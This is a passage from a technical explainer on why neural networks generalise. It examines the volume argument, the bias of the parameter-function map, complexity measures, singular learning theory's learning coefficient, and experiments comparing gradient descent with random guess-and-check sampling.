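Mingard and colleagues measured the totals directly by recording the estimated complexity of each random draw. This method works even if no function appears twice, so it avoids the main weakness of measuring volumes one at a time. At *σ*_w = 1 the draws were spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity, as expected if *α* = 1. At *σ*_w = 8 they were heavily concentrated at the complex end.

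They conclude that the bias in ordinary networks "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. "Exactly" is a strong word for this evidence, because the Lempel–Ziv measure stretches the scale for complex strings, as the supplement acknowledges. A distribution that looks flat on this scale might slope on another.

### What training data change

Even if a random network is as likely to be complex as simple, volume could still explain why trained networks learn simple functions. The training data rule out most functions at every level of complexity, which changes the relative probability of the levels.

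Suppose the target has a complexity of 20 bits, there are 128 levels of complexity, and *α* = 1. The target's volume is then 2^(−20), on a scale where the total at each level is 1. A function that has nothing to do with the target has a chance of 1/2 of matching it on any one input, so it fits *m* training examples with a probability of 2^(−*m*). On average, the unrelated functions that still fit have a combined volume of

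128 × 2^(−m) = 2^(7 − m)

After 10 examples, the unrelated functions that fit have a combined volume of 2^(−3), more than 100,000 times the target's, so a random setting that fits is almost certain to compute something unrelated to the target. After 27 examples the two volumes are equal, and after 40 the target's volume is about 8,000 times larger.

Suppose *α* = 1/2. The target's volume is 2^(−10), while the functions at the most complex level have a total volume of 2^64 before any examples. After 40 examples, those that still fit have a total of 2^24, about 17 billion times the target's volume. Their total falls to the target's volume only after 74 examples, more than half of all the possible inputs. This modest change in *α* nearly triples the number of examples needed.

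So the volume argument can work even if a network isn't simple before training, provided volume falls steeply enough with complexity. The complex functions, which are mostly wrong about the data, must not have more total volume than the target before the data eliminate them. If the target is complex, they have more volume than it for much longer. With *α* = 1 and a target of 100 bits, the two volumes would be equal only after 107 of the 128 inputs.

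This calculation leaves out functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs. Such functions are more likely to fit the examples. A function that is wrong on a share *ε* of inputs fits *m* random examples with probability about (1 − *ε*)^*m*, so one that is wrong on a single input out of 128 fits 64 examples more than half the time. But these functions give the right output on nearly all the unseen inputs, so a learner that chose one would still generalise well.

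Mingard and colleagues based their predictions on this formula. For each level of complexity, they found the five functions with the fewest errors, averaged (1 − *ε*)^*m* over them, and multiplied the average by the share of random settings that produce functions of that complexity. The average peaked near the complexity of the target, and the peak became sharper with more examples. Using one function or fifty instead of five changed little.

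One can also argue in the opposite direction, from trained networks to volumes. Suppose that training usually finds simple functions even when complex ones would fit the data as well, and that it finds each function about as often as randomly sampling settings that fit the data would. Then random settings that fit the data also tend to give simple functions, and the preference for simple functions comes from the parameter-function map and not from gradient descent. But this argument assumes that trained networks compute simple functions, so it can't also explain why they do.

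### Simple functions that random networks rarely compute

Premise 2 also has exceptions among individual functions. Mingard and colleagues describe a function of five binary inputs that outputs 1 exactly when the last two inputs are the same, so its outputs, listed in order, are 1001 repeated eight times. Few functions have a shorter description, but it never appeared in a hundred million random draws.

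Its volume is therefore probably below about 3 in 100 million. That is very low for such a simple function, but it could still be higher than the average for all functions of five digits, which is about 2 in 10 billion, so we can't tell whether simplicity gave this function any advantage.

The parity function is another difficult case. It outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd, so a short program can compute it by counting. But changing any digit reverses the output. A learner that tends to give similar inputs similar outputs will therefore tend to get parity wrong, and Mingard and colleagues found that trained networks could do worse on it than random guessing. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that such functions must exist, since a learner that beats guessing on some targets has to do worse than guessing on others.

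The upper limit on volume can't rule out exceptions like these. It would also hold for a network that could compute only linear functions, or only "always 0" and "always 1", because every function with a large volume would still be simple. Such a network could learn almost nothing, so the upper limit alone doesn't explain why real networks can learn so many things.

To show that networks are general learners in the way that Solomonoff's predictor is, we would need a lower limit for every simple function, something like

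V(f) ≥ 2^(−cK(f) − d)

where *c* and *d* are constants that don't depend on the function. Someone who used guess and check could then learn any function from a number of examples roughly proportional to its complexity.

A function with little volume can be simple even if nearly every weight must have the right value, so this limit can't be derived by counting those weights. The list of weights is only one way to describe a function, and there may be a much shorter one. For example, a program can use a loop to repeat an operation a thousand times, but an ordinary network passes its input through each layer once, so it may need separate weights for every repetition. The function then has a short program but very little volume.

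Copying a binary number is a simple example of this. A program can apply one instruction to every digit, but a fully connected network has separate weights for each output digit. If the network is trained only on odd numbers, the last digit is always 1, and learning to copy the other digits doesn't affect the weights for the last one. It may well output 1 there for even numbers too.

No fixed network can satisfy the lower limit for all short programs, because some of them run far too long for the network to imitate. At best, a lower limit could hold for functions that are simple in a narrower sense. The guarantee based on narrow networks is an example, which uses the number of hidden units instead of program length as the measure of simplicity.

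### What the complexity proxies measure

The experiments used proxies, and how much they support premise 2 depends on how well those proxies capture simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the Lempel–Ziv measure with four others on the functions of seven digits:

- entropy, which is low when nearly all the outputs are the same
- the number of operations in a short logical formula for the function
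- how often changing one or two input digits changes the output
- the critical sample ratio

All five measures were correlated with each other, and functions with large volumes scored low on each, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one compression method.

Entropy is the weakest of the five complexity measures. The string 10101010… is highly regular, but has the highest possible entropy because half of its digits are 1s. If networks were biased only towards functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s, all functions with equal numbers of each should be equally hard to learn. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this with target functions that had exactly 64 of each. Networks still made fewer errors on targets with lower Lempel–Ziv complexity, so the bias is not only towards functions with unequal numbers of 0s and 1s.

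Measures of complexity that agree about most functions can still disagree about particular ones. Parity has a short program, but it is the most sensitive function possible, and no function of seven digits needs a longer formula of the kind Valle Pérez and colleagues used (a list of cases joined by "or"). Parity is difficult for networks, so here sensitivity and formula length predict their behaviour better than the length of the shortest program does.

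Some evidence suggests that networks also recognise patterns that the compressor misses. They did better than guessing on some targets with the highest Lempel–Ziv score, but not on truly random ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues infer that the bias reflects a stronger notion of complexity than the Lempel–Ziv measure. But they generated these targets by drawing random weights for the same kind of network, so the targets were already functions that such networks tend to compute. The result may therefore reflect what the learner and the targets had in common more than simplicity in general.

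These experiments do not measure Kolmogorov complexity, because for strings of only 128 bits, switching to a different universal machine could reverse almost any ranking of their complexity. The string also depends on the order in which we list the inputs. The experiments used numerical order, and Mingard and colleagues argue that a much more complicated order would be misleading, because describing it would take extra bits. Numerical order is a sensible convention, but it relies on people already agreeing about which orders are natural, much as a preference for "green" over "grue" does.

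It is even less clear how results for binary strings apply to photographs. Complexity there depends largely on whether similar pictures get the same label, and a list of outputs doesn't record which inputs are similar. One reply is that most measures of complexity rank functions in much the same way, so a result that holds for several of them should hold for the right one. But that agreement was found on short binary inputs, and it could fail for a different kind of input with its own notion of closeness.

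The critical sample ratio takes closeness into account, which is why both groups used it for pictures. But a low ratio means that a function is smooth, so its output rarely changes between nearby inputs. Very smooth functions tend to have short descriptions, but many functions with short descriptions, such as parity, are not smooth. If networks mainly favour smoothness, that could explain how they interpolate between similar pictures, but it would give much less reason to expect them to find whatever short rule fits their data.

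## Measuring the volume around a trained solution

When a network gives yes-or-no outputs on a short list of inputs, each function it can compute usually fills a region of its parameter space, so we can draw random settings and count how many compute each function. This doesn't work if the outputs vary continuously. Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight *w*₁ and then by another weight *w*₂, with both weights between −1 and 1. It halves every input only if the product of the weights is exactly 0.5. The settings that satisfy this form a pair of curves, which have no area, so a random setting has zero probability of halving its input. The same is true for any other multiplier.

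We can still compare functions by choosing a tolerance *ε* and measuring, for each function, the volume of the settings that approximate it with an error of at most *ε*. As *ε* gets smaller, this volume shrinks much faster for some functions than for others.

### How fast the volume shrinks

A loss measures how wrong a setting is, and is zero for a perfect setting. Suppose the correct output of the network above is always 0, and we test it on the input 1. Its squared error is *w*₁²*w*₂². A different network multiplies each of two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. If its correct output is also always 0, and we test it on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), its total squared error is *w*₁² + *w*₂².

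The loss *w*₁² + *w*₂² is zero only if both weights are zero. The settings with a loss of at most *ε* form a disc of area π*ε* around that point. For *ε* = 0.0001, this area is about 0.0003, out of a total area of 4. The loss *w*₁²*w*₂² is zero if either weight is zero, so its zero-loss settings form a cross. The settings with a loss of at most 0.0001 form a thickened cross with an area of about 0.22, about 700 times that of the disc.

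| Loss | Perfect settings | Area for *ε* = 0.01 | Area for *ε* = 0.0001 | Area for *ε* = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | A point | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 |
| *w*₁² | A line | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| *w*₁²*w*₂² | Two crossing lines | 1.3 | 0.22 | 0.032 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the disc shrinks by the same factor, but the strip around the line shrinks by a factor of only 10 and the cross by a factor of six or seven. Mathematicians call a solution degenerate if the loss is unusually flat in some direction around it, as it is along a line of perfect settings.

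### The learning coefficient

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe built singular learning theory on the study of degenerate solutions. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, state its central result about volume. As *ε* approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1)

Here *λ* is the learning coefficient, *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity, and *c* is a constant. The disc has *λ* = 1, while the strip and the cross both have *λ* = 1/2. The cross has *m* = 2 because its lines meet, and the extra logarithm makes its volume shrink slightly more slowly than the strip's. The result requires the weights to stay within a bounded region and the loss to be analytic, which is a strong kind of smoothness.

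If a network has *d* parameters and the solution is not degenerate, the learning coefficient *λ* is *d*/2. Degeneracy makes *λ* smaller, and a solution with a smaller *λ* keeps more of its volume as the tolerance shrinks.

Some degeneracy is the same everywhere in parameter space. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the function. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, agrees that degeneracy would be a boring technicality if it were all like this. He finds it interesting because different regions of parameter space have different kinds of symmetry.

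A network with one hidden unit shows why this matters for the volume argument. The unit multiplies two inputs by weights *b*₁ and *b*₂ and adds the products, and the network multiplies the sum by a third weight, *a*. The network computes "always 0" whenever *a* is zero, whatever *b*₁ and *b*₂ are, so *λ* is 1/2. It computes "half of the first input" only when two conditions hold, *a* × *b*₁ is 0.5 and *b*₂ is zero, so *λ* is 1. If all three weights lie between −1 and 1 and we test the network on (1, 0) and (0, 1) again, "always 0" has about 220 times as much volume as "half of the first input" at a tolerance of 0.0001, and about 2,200 times as much at 0.000001.

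This is the continuous version of the spare weights in networks with only a few possible values per weight.

The same function can have different coefficients at different settings. The network also computes "always 0" if *b*₁ and *b*₂ are both zero and *a* is 0.5, but near that setting two conditions must be met, so *λ* is 1. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a version that counts only the settings in a region around a chosen one. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the coefficient of a region is the smallest one found anywhere in it, so widening the region can lower the coefficient but never raise it. In the example, it drops from 1 to 1/2 once the region is wide enough to include settings where *a* is zero.

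### Fit against volume

In singular learning theory, the learner is Bayesian, so it weights each parameter setting by its starting probability multiplied by the probability that the setting gives to the data. A setting with an average log loss of *L* per example, in natural logarithms, gives *n* examples a probability of e^(−*nL*).

Now take a solution with loss *L* and all the nearby settings with a loss of at most *L* + 1/*n*. Over *n* examples they lose at most one extra unit in total, so they give the data almost as much probability as the solution does. Their volume is roughly *n*^(−*λ*), from the formula above with *ε* = 1/*n*. The region's total weight is therefore about e^(−*nL*) × *n*^(−*λ*). The free energy *F* is minus the logarithm of this weight:

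F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The learner gives most weight to the region with the lowest free energy. A region can have a low free energy because it fits the data well, which makes *L* small, or because it has a large volume, which makes *λ* small. The fit term grows in proportion to the number of examples, but the volume term grows only with the logarithm of that number, so with enough examples the region that fits better always gets more weight.

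Suppose a roomy region has a loss of 0.51 and a coefficient of 5, while a cramped region has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 20. If we ignore constants, the roomy region has about 180,000 times as much weight as the cramped one after 13,000 examples. After 16,000 examples, the cramped region has more than two million times as much weight as the roomy one. Urdshals and colleagues describe these sudden reversals as phase transitions. They also report Watanabe's result that Bayesian learning's expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by about *λ*/*n*. This result is the theory's main link between volume and generalisation, and it assumes that training cases and new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution.

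### A bound for any series of cases

Bushnaq's limit for neural networks, in his post for Goodfire, removes that assumption. He considers a Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on all settings in a large box and predicts *N* labels one after another, seeing the correct label each time. Choose any setting *w*\* and any tolerance *ε*. Then, measured as expected log loss in bits,

total error of the learner ≤ total error of w\* + Nε + C(w\*, ε)

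where

C(w\*, ε) = −log₂(share of settings that match w\* to within ε)

To match *w*\*, a parameter setting must give each label nearly the same probability as *w*\* does, for every possible input. If *ε* is 0.01, for example, the two probabilities must differ by less than 1 per cent of their size.

The proof extends the result that a Bayesian mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log₂ of the predictor's starting weight. The settings that match *w*\* have a combined starting weight equal to their share, which gives the term *C*. Their loss on each case can be up to *ε* bits higher than that of *w*\*, which gives the term *Nε*.

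Suppose a share of 2^(−1,000) of the settings match a good setting to within a tolerance *ε* of 0.01. After 10,000 cases, the learner has lost at most 1,100 bits more than that setting, or 0.11 bits per case. After a million cases, the limit is 11,000 bits, nearly all of it from the tolerance, so a smaller *ε* gives a tighter limit. If *C* grows as a learning coefficient of 50 implies, reducing *ε* to 0.0001 raises *C* from 1,000 to about 1,330 bits but reduces the limit from 11,000 to about 1,430 bits. Bushnaq leaves open whether *C* grows in this way.

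The bound doesn't assume anything about where inputs come from, because it is stricter about which settings count. Watanabe's theory counts a setting if its average error on the training distribution is small. In Bushnaq's, a setting that agrees with *w*\* on every outdoor photograph but not on indoor ones doesn't count. Bushnaq therefore presumes that *C* is at least as large as the corresponding quantity in Watanabe's theory, and asks how much larger it tends to be in practice. If some inputs will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, we can leave them out and may get a better bound.

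The bound applies to Bayesian learning, and gradient descent may behave differently. The bound implies that the learner will do well if some parameter setting predicts well and has plenty of volume around it, but it does not imply that simple functions have such settings.

### Network priors and program priors

Two conjectures in the same post would give a reason, if true. They compare a learner that starts with equal weight on all network parameter settings to one that starts with equal weight on all programs of a fixed length that run with limited time and memory.

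Conjecture 1 is that programs do almost as well as networks. The program learner's total error would be at most the sum of any network setting's total error, *C* for that setting, the length of a program that describes the network's design, and some terms for limited precision. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network.

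Conjecture 2 is that networks do almost as well as programs. The network learner's total error would be at most the sum of any program's total error, that program's length, a term for building the computer inside the network, and a tolerance. If both conjectures held, replacing programs with network settings would differ little from changing programming languages. Every short program that ran within the limits would then have a large volume of settings, and premise 2 would have support that doesn't depend on experiments.

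Bushnaq expects Conjecture 2 to fail for arbitrary designs. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomial coefficients acts much like a uniform prior over programs. The conjecture might hold for designs that can simulate a computer, such as recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, or transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them back.

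He first thought this ability would be enough, but he could not complete a proof for transformers, and he explains why in a comment on Goodfire's post. Suppose the network stores each bit of a program in one ReLU unit. A short program leaves many units unused, and a large negative bias can keep an unused unit's output at zero as long as its other weights stay within limits. The proof requires those weights to be completely free, but if the incoming weights are too large, they outweigh the bias and the unit interferes with the calculation.

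As a result, his attempts kept giving a bound that multiplies the program's length by a number greater than 1. With a multiplier of 2, for example, a 100-bit program would count as 200 bits. Such a bound would still be valuable, because it would guarantee short programs a share of the volume, though a smaller one.

### The probability of drawing a trained network at random

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried to measure the volume around real trained networks. Guess and check doesn't work for this because the probabilities are far too small. Scherlis and Belrose instead start from the trained setting and move in a straight line in a random direction until the network's outputs differ from the original outputs by more than a fixed amount. They record the distance, repeat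 this for many directions, and calculate the volume of the region from the distances.

They measure the difference in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from using one network's probabilities when the other's are correct. Their usual limit is 0.01, in natural-logarithm units. They weight each part of the region by its probability density under the normal distributions used to draw the network's starting weights, so the result is the probability that the starting weights fall in the region.

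They applied the method to a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, an image network with 3.4 million, and Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million. For Pythia 31M, they estimate that randomly drawn parameters have a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the region around the trained solution.

They also compared two versions of the image network, both of which fitted the training data. One was "poisoned", meaning that its training also rewarded bad performance on a separate set of pictures, so it generalised worse. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But its volume was the larger of the two for much of training, and fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when its results on the separate set and on ordinary new pictures diverged.

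The main weakness is that the estimates are probably far too low. For example, the perfect settings for the loss *w*₁² form a line. At a tolerance of 0.0001 the true area is 0.04, but a random direction from the centre rarely points nearly along the line. If we measured the distance to the region's edge in one random direction and assumed the region was a disc of that radius, we would get an area of less than 0.00063 half the time. With millions of parameters, nearly all the volume lies in directions that random sampling almost never finds. Scherlis and Belrose say the plain method's estimates are very likely to be millions of orders of magnitude too low.

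They improved it by using records from the training algorithm to sample flatter directions more often, which raised the estimates considerably. They also show that an estimate is very unlikely to be much too high, so each one is in practice a lower limit. But they don't know how close the improved estimates are to the true values. Comparing the poisoned and normal networks therefore means comparing two lower limits, and part of the gap could come from one limit being looser.

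The Pythia estimate also doesn't yet show that the trained network is any simpler than a plain list of its weights. A probability of one in 10^360,000,000 corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits, while storing the 31 million weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers takes about 1 billion bits.

The measured volumes also show no sign of degeneracy. When the researchers varied the tolerance, the volume changed as *ε*^(*d*/2), the rate for a solution with no flat directions. They suggest that this is because they measured changes in the outputs instead of the training loss, or because the bell curves cut off the flat directions. Sampling along straight lines may also be responsible, because if the difference in outputs grows with the square of the distance along every line sampled, the method gives *ε*^(*d*/2) even when the true volume shrinks more slowly.

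### Learning coefficients and compression

If a solution has a large volume around it, its weights don't need to be very precise, so we should be able to store them in fewer bits. Urdshals and colleagues make this exact for a sender and a receiver who share a network design. To send data, the sender first transmits a setting that is accurate enough, then the data in a code based on that setting's predictions. They prove that a code exists in which the extra cost, compared with knowing the true probabilities from the start, is about *λ* ln *n*. A less formal argument gives the number of bits needed for each of *d* weights:

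bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

They tested the connection on Pythia language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using copies saved at different stages of training. For each copy, they rounded every weight to the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid. They then made the grid coarser until the loss rose by 0.5, and recorded how many grid values remained.

To estimate the learning coefficient, they moved the weights randomly near the trained setting, with a pull towards lower loss and another back towards that setting, and measured how much the average loss rose. Moving along a flat direction doesn't raise the loss, so a degenerate solution gives a low estimate.

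Over a large part of training, copies with higher estimated coefficients needed finer grids. A straight line fitted this relation closely (R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit), though the fits leave out some of the copies. The relation was less clear when the researchers damaged the networks in other ways. When they replaced grids of weights with products of smaller grids, compression mostly became harder as the coefficient rose, but the trend flattened for the largest model late in training. When they removed parts of the models at random, the curves were too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

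A close fit is also easier to get here than it sounds, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training would correlate. Within each model, the estimated coefficient and the required grid both mostly rise during training, and the researchers note that plotting the grid against training time gives a similar curve. Comparing networks with the same amount of training and the same loss but different coefficients would give better evidence.

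The absolute values are harder to believe. The estimated coefficients are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, and the researchers list this among the method's serious problems. Taken literally, the formula above would then imply that a few hundred bits, about as many as it takes to store a few words of text, can specify an entire language model to within the 0.5 tolerance. This isn't a fair test, because the formula leaves out constants and is meant for small tolerances, but it shows that the estimates can't be used to measure total complexity.

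The errors have several possible causes. The estimates depend on the inverse temperature, which controls how strongly the loss restrains the random wandering, and the only value with a theoretical justification made them unstable. The known guarantees for the wandering require conditions that networks may not meet, such as very long runs, and each run on the larger models had only 100 steps. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare copies of one model under identical conditions and hope that the errors affect all the copies alike.

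### Does the theory explain generalisation?

Joar Skalse, who also worked on the 2019 proof about lopsided functions, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, because its theorems apply to far too many learners. His example is a learner with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four. It has more parameters than it needs and its loss is analytic, so it meets the theory's assumptions, yet he would not expect it to generalise well. The assumptions must therefore leave out whatever makes networks generalise. He thinks this is the parameter-function map, which determines which functions have large volumes.

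The two-weight network from the start of this section illustrates the same point. "Always 0" has the most volume there because the lines of perfect settings cross. Suppose we add a fixed, very complicated function *g* to the network's output. The settings on the cross now compute *g*, and there may be no settings that compute "always 0". Every volume and learning coefficient is unchanged, and the theorems still hold, but the function with the most volume is now a complicated one.

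One reply to Skalse's post points out that many settings of the polynomial learner also compute the zero function, because several parameters can vary freely once others are zero. We can't tell whether the learner favours complicated polynomials or simple ones without calculating the coefficients. This is a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't affect the case of *g*.

Defenders of the theory also say that it was never meant to explain everything. It shows that surplus parameters need not ruin generalisation in Bayesian learning, because the error depends on *λ* rather than on the number of parameters. In their view, it explains how good generalisation is possible, and finding which functions have a low *λ* in a particular network is a further task. Skalse and his critics disagree less about the mathematics than about how much of the explanation depends on that task. For the volume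 argument, most of the explanation depends on it, because premise 2 is a claim about which functions have the larger volumes.

Another objection is that the learning coefficient describes the limit of infinite data, where *ε* approaches zero, and can mislead at the tolerance we care about. The loss *w*₁² + 0.000001*w*₂² has a single perfect setting, so its learning coefficient is 1, the same as for the disc. But at a tolerance of 0.0001 the second term is too small to matter, and the area is about 0.04, the same as for the strip. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* describes a case of this kind in wide networks, where each unit's weights look like a random draw from a fixed distribution and the output is approximately right because many units' errors average out. The region around any exact degenerate solution then doesn't control the free energy. Defenders answer that it is an empirical question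 whether the limit is a good guide for real networks, and Bushnaq reports that the formulas seem to work fairly well on finite data.

### From a low coefficient to a simple function

Part of the link between simplicity and the learning coefficient *λ* is easy to prove. Suppose a network computes a function whenever *k* of its weights have the right values, whatever the others are. If the loss is smooth, it stays within about *ε* of its minimum when each of the *k* weights is within roughly √*ε* of its right value. The volume of parameter settings with such a low loss is then at least a constant times *ε*^(*k*/2), so *λ* is at most *k*/2. Functions that a small part of the network can compute therefore have low coefficients.

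Nobody has proved the converse, that a low coefficient means the function is simple in a sense we can define without mentioning the network. The example of *g* shows that it can't be true for every design. If the design is simple, the general upper limit on volume implies that functions with large volumes have short descriptions. But a coefficient is only the rate at which volume shrinks as the tolerance does, and the constant *c* can outweigh it at any tolerance we can use. At *ε* = 0.01, lowering the coefficient from 20 to 10 multiplies the volume by 10^20, but in a network with millions of weights the constants could easily differ by more than that.

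Urdshals and colleagues avoid the difficulty through their definition of simplicity. In their code, a function with more volume gets a shorter codeword because it is "simpler according to the model's own implicit bias". If simplicity means this, premise 2 is true of every network, including the one with *g* built in. The argument then depends entirely on premise 4, and defending that premise requires explaining why the functions worth learning would be simple according to one particular network's bias.

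## Whether training finds functions in proportion to their volume

Premise 3 of the volume argument is that training finds functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to their volume. We can test this by comparing trained networks with networks found by a method that depends only on volume. The premise is true if both methods produce the same functions equally often. Otherwise, gradient descent makes some functions more likely than their volume alone would.

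### Guess and check

Guess and check, which draws random settings until one fits all the training data, depends on volume alone. Let *V*(*f*) be the volume of a function that fits, and let *S* be the total volume of all the functions that fit. Each draw gives *f* with probability *V*(*f*). With probability 1 − *S* the setting doesn't fit, and we draw again. The probability of ending with *f* is therefore

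V(f) × (1 + (1 − S) + (1 − S)² + ...) = V(f) / S

This is the probability that the prior over functions gives to *f* once we discard every function that doesn't fit the data. Guess and check therefore draws one function from what Bayesians call the posterior, which is the prior updated on the data. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that gradient descent gives roughly the same results as guess and check, but much faster.

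According to the rival account, gradient descent has an implicit bias: it favors some solutions over others because of where the weights start and how they move, not because of anything built into the measure of error. For example, suppose a network multiplies two inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the products, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the output 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 will fit. Both weights affect the error equally, so gradient descent always changes them by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. If both start at zero, they end at 0.5 and 0.5 rather than at, say, 10 and −9, which fit just as well.

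This bias need not conflict with premise 3. Suppose we draw the starting weights for gradient descent from two bell curves of equal width centred on zero, and guess and check uses the same curves and accepts only tiny errors. The sum and difference of the weights are then independent, so keeping only the draws that add up to 1 does not change the distribution of the difference. Gradient descent does not change it either, so the two methods give the same solutions equally often. But if gradient descent starts from much smaller weights than guess and check uses, its solutions cluster around 0.5 and 0.5, while those of guess and check are spread widely.

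The exact match depends on the network being linear in its weights, which real networks are not. Another known bias concerns the margin, the distance from the boundary where the network's answer changes to the nearest training example. When a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the largest margin. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) cites this 2018 result as one reason to credit the training method. Guess and check accepts any boundary that separates the classes, even one that nearly touches an example.

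### Noise as a source of sampling

One theoretical reason to expect agreement is that each step of stochastic gradient descent is partly random, because it uses a random batch of examples. Physicists use the Langevin equation to describe a particle that rolls downhill while random collisions knock it about. If the collisions have the right strength, the share of time the particle spends in each region eventually matches the Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that stochastic gradient descent would follow this equation if its noise were equally strong in every direction and constant throughout training. The probability of ending in a given valley of the loss would then depend on the valley's width as well as its depth.

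The noise in real training doesn't generally meet these conditions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes training with a constant step size, which first heads for a good solution and then bounces around it. With a suitable step size, the bouncing approximates a posterior. But this only describes what happens near one solution after training has reached it. Training would have to travel between distant solutions many times to visit them in the right proportions, and no ordinary training run lasts long enough for that.

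### Poisoned solutions

Bad solutions exist, because a network large enough to fit random labels can also fit the training data and get everything else wrong. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, asked why training doesn't find them. They made some by "poisoning" the training with extra, wrongly labelled examples, and estimated the volume around each solution from distances in 3,000 random directions. Scherlis and Belrose later refined this method.

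Huang and colleagues found that, for photographs of house numbers, the regions around normal solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around poisoned ones. They concluded that training would almost never find a bad solution. They also trained an image network with eleven gradient methods and two methods that don't use gradients. With all thirteen, the network generalised far better than a linear model, which they took as a sign that the choice of method matters less than the shape of the loss.

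A difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude in volume can come from a small difference in width. In a network with a million weights, a region 2.3 per cent wider in every direction has 10^10,000 times the volume. The house-number results also came from only four training runs.

A more serious problem is that the comparison is between individual solutions. Even if each bad solution has a tiny volume, there could be so many of them that together they have more volume than the good ones, just as complex functions can have more total volume than simple ones. Scherlis and Belrose's later comparison of a poisoned network with a normal one has the same limitation. To find out which kind of solution has more total volume, we have to sample from all the parameter settings that fit the training data.

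### A million trained networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the probabilities of individual functions. They trained a million networks to tell even digits from odd ones. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the training data were 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They stopped training each network as soon as it got every training image right, then recorded its answers for 100 other images. If we count each pattern of answers as a function, 2^100, or about 10^30, functions fit the training data.

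Guess and check would take far too long with 10,000 training images, so the researchers drew a million samples using the bell-curve approximation for infinitely wide networks. The trained networks and the samples had 913 functions in common. These functions made up 97.70 per cent of the trained networks and 99.96 per cent of the samples, and their frequencies in the two sets usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The trained networks misclassified 1.88 per cent of the test images on average, compared with 1.61 per cent for the samples.

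The frequencies were also strongly correlated for other network designs, several variants of gradient descent, and datasets of clothing pictures, film reviews and radar readings. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the parameter-function map is the main source of inductive bias and that the training method adjusts it only slightly.

There are reasons to be cautious about this agreement. Both methods got about 98 of the 100 images right, so nearly all the functions they both found gave the correct answers with a few mistakes. The researchers could predict how often a set of mistakes occurred by multiplying the separate probabilities of getting each image wrong. The agreement therefore largely reflects which digits are hard to read, and two quite different learners might agree on that.

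The sampling also differed somewhat from guess and check, which requires only that each output on the training images have the right sign. The sampling treated the labels as 1 and −1 and favoured functions whose outputs were close to those numbers. A function that barely gets a training image right passes guess and check but does badly under this sampling, so the sampling may have built in some of the preference for large margins that, on the rival account, comes from gradient descent. In other experiments the researchers used an approximation that required only the right sign, but they compared only functions that training had already found.

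A third comparison in the same paper is less favourable to premise 3. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how an infinitely wide network changes under gradient descent with tiny steps. The functions that Mingard and colleagues obtained from this theory made up only 77.5 per cent of the Bayesian samples and 65.8 per cent of the trained networks. Berchenko argues that in very wide networks gradient descent and guess and check give the same distribution, which would make the training method irrelevant to generalisation. The gap between the kernel's functions and the samples suggests that the two distributions are similar but not identical.

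### Guess and check on real networks

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran guess and check on finite networks. They also used Pattern Search, which improves the weights by trial and error without computing gradients. With few training examples, both methods reached test accuracy comparable to stochastic gradient descent's. They therefore proposed the volume hypothesis, that most of the parameter settings that fit the training data, measured by volume, also generalise well.

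Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and found two problems with it. The first was that Chiang and colleagues had drawn the starting weights uniformly from between −1 and 1. These weights are much larger than usual and produce very large outputs. As soon as such a network gets its training examples right, its error is almost zero, so gradient descent barely changes it further and the boundary stays close to the training examples.

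Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small image networks on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With large starting weights, gradient descent reached an average test accuracy of 83.6 per cent, and guess and check reached 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, gradient descent's accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent. The accuracy of guess and check hardly changed, because the size of the weights has no effect on the volumes in these ReLU networks.

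The second problem was the measure Chiang and colleagues used to compare networks with a similar quality of fit. A network's raw loss can fall towards zero just because the weights grow, so they corrected for the size of the weights. But this correction affects narrow and wide networks differently, and it made guess and check appear to improve with width. When Peleg and Hein corrected instead for how quickly the output changes with the input, guess and check appeared to get worse with width. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on test accuracy, which needs no correction.

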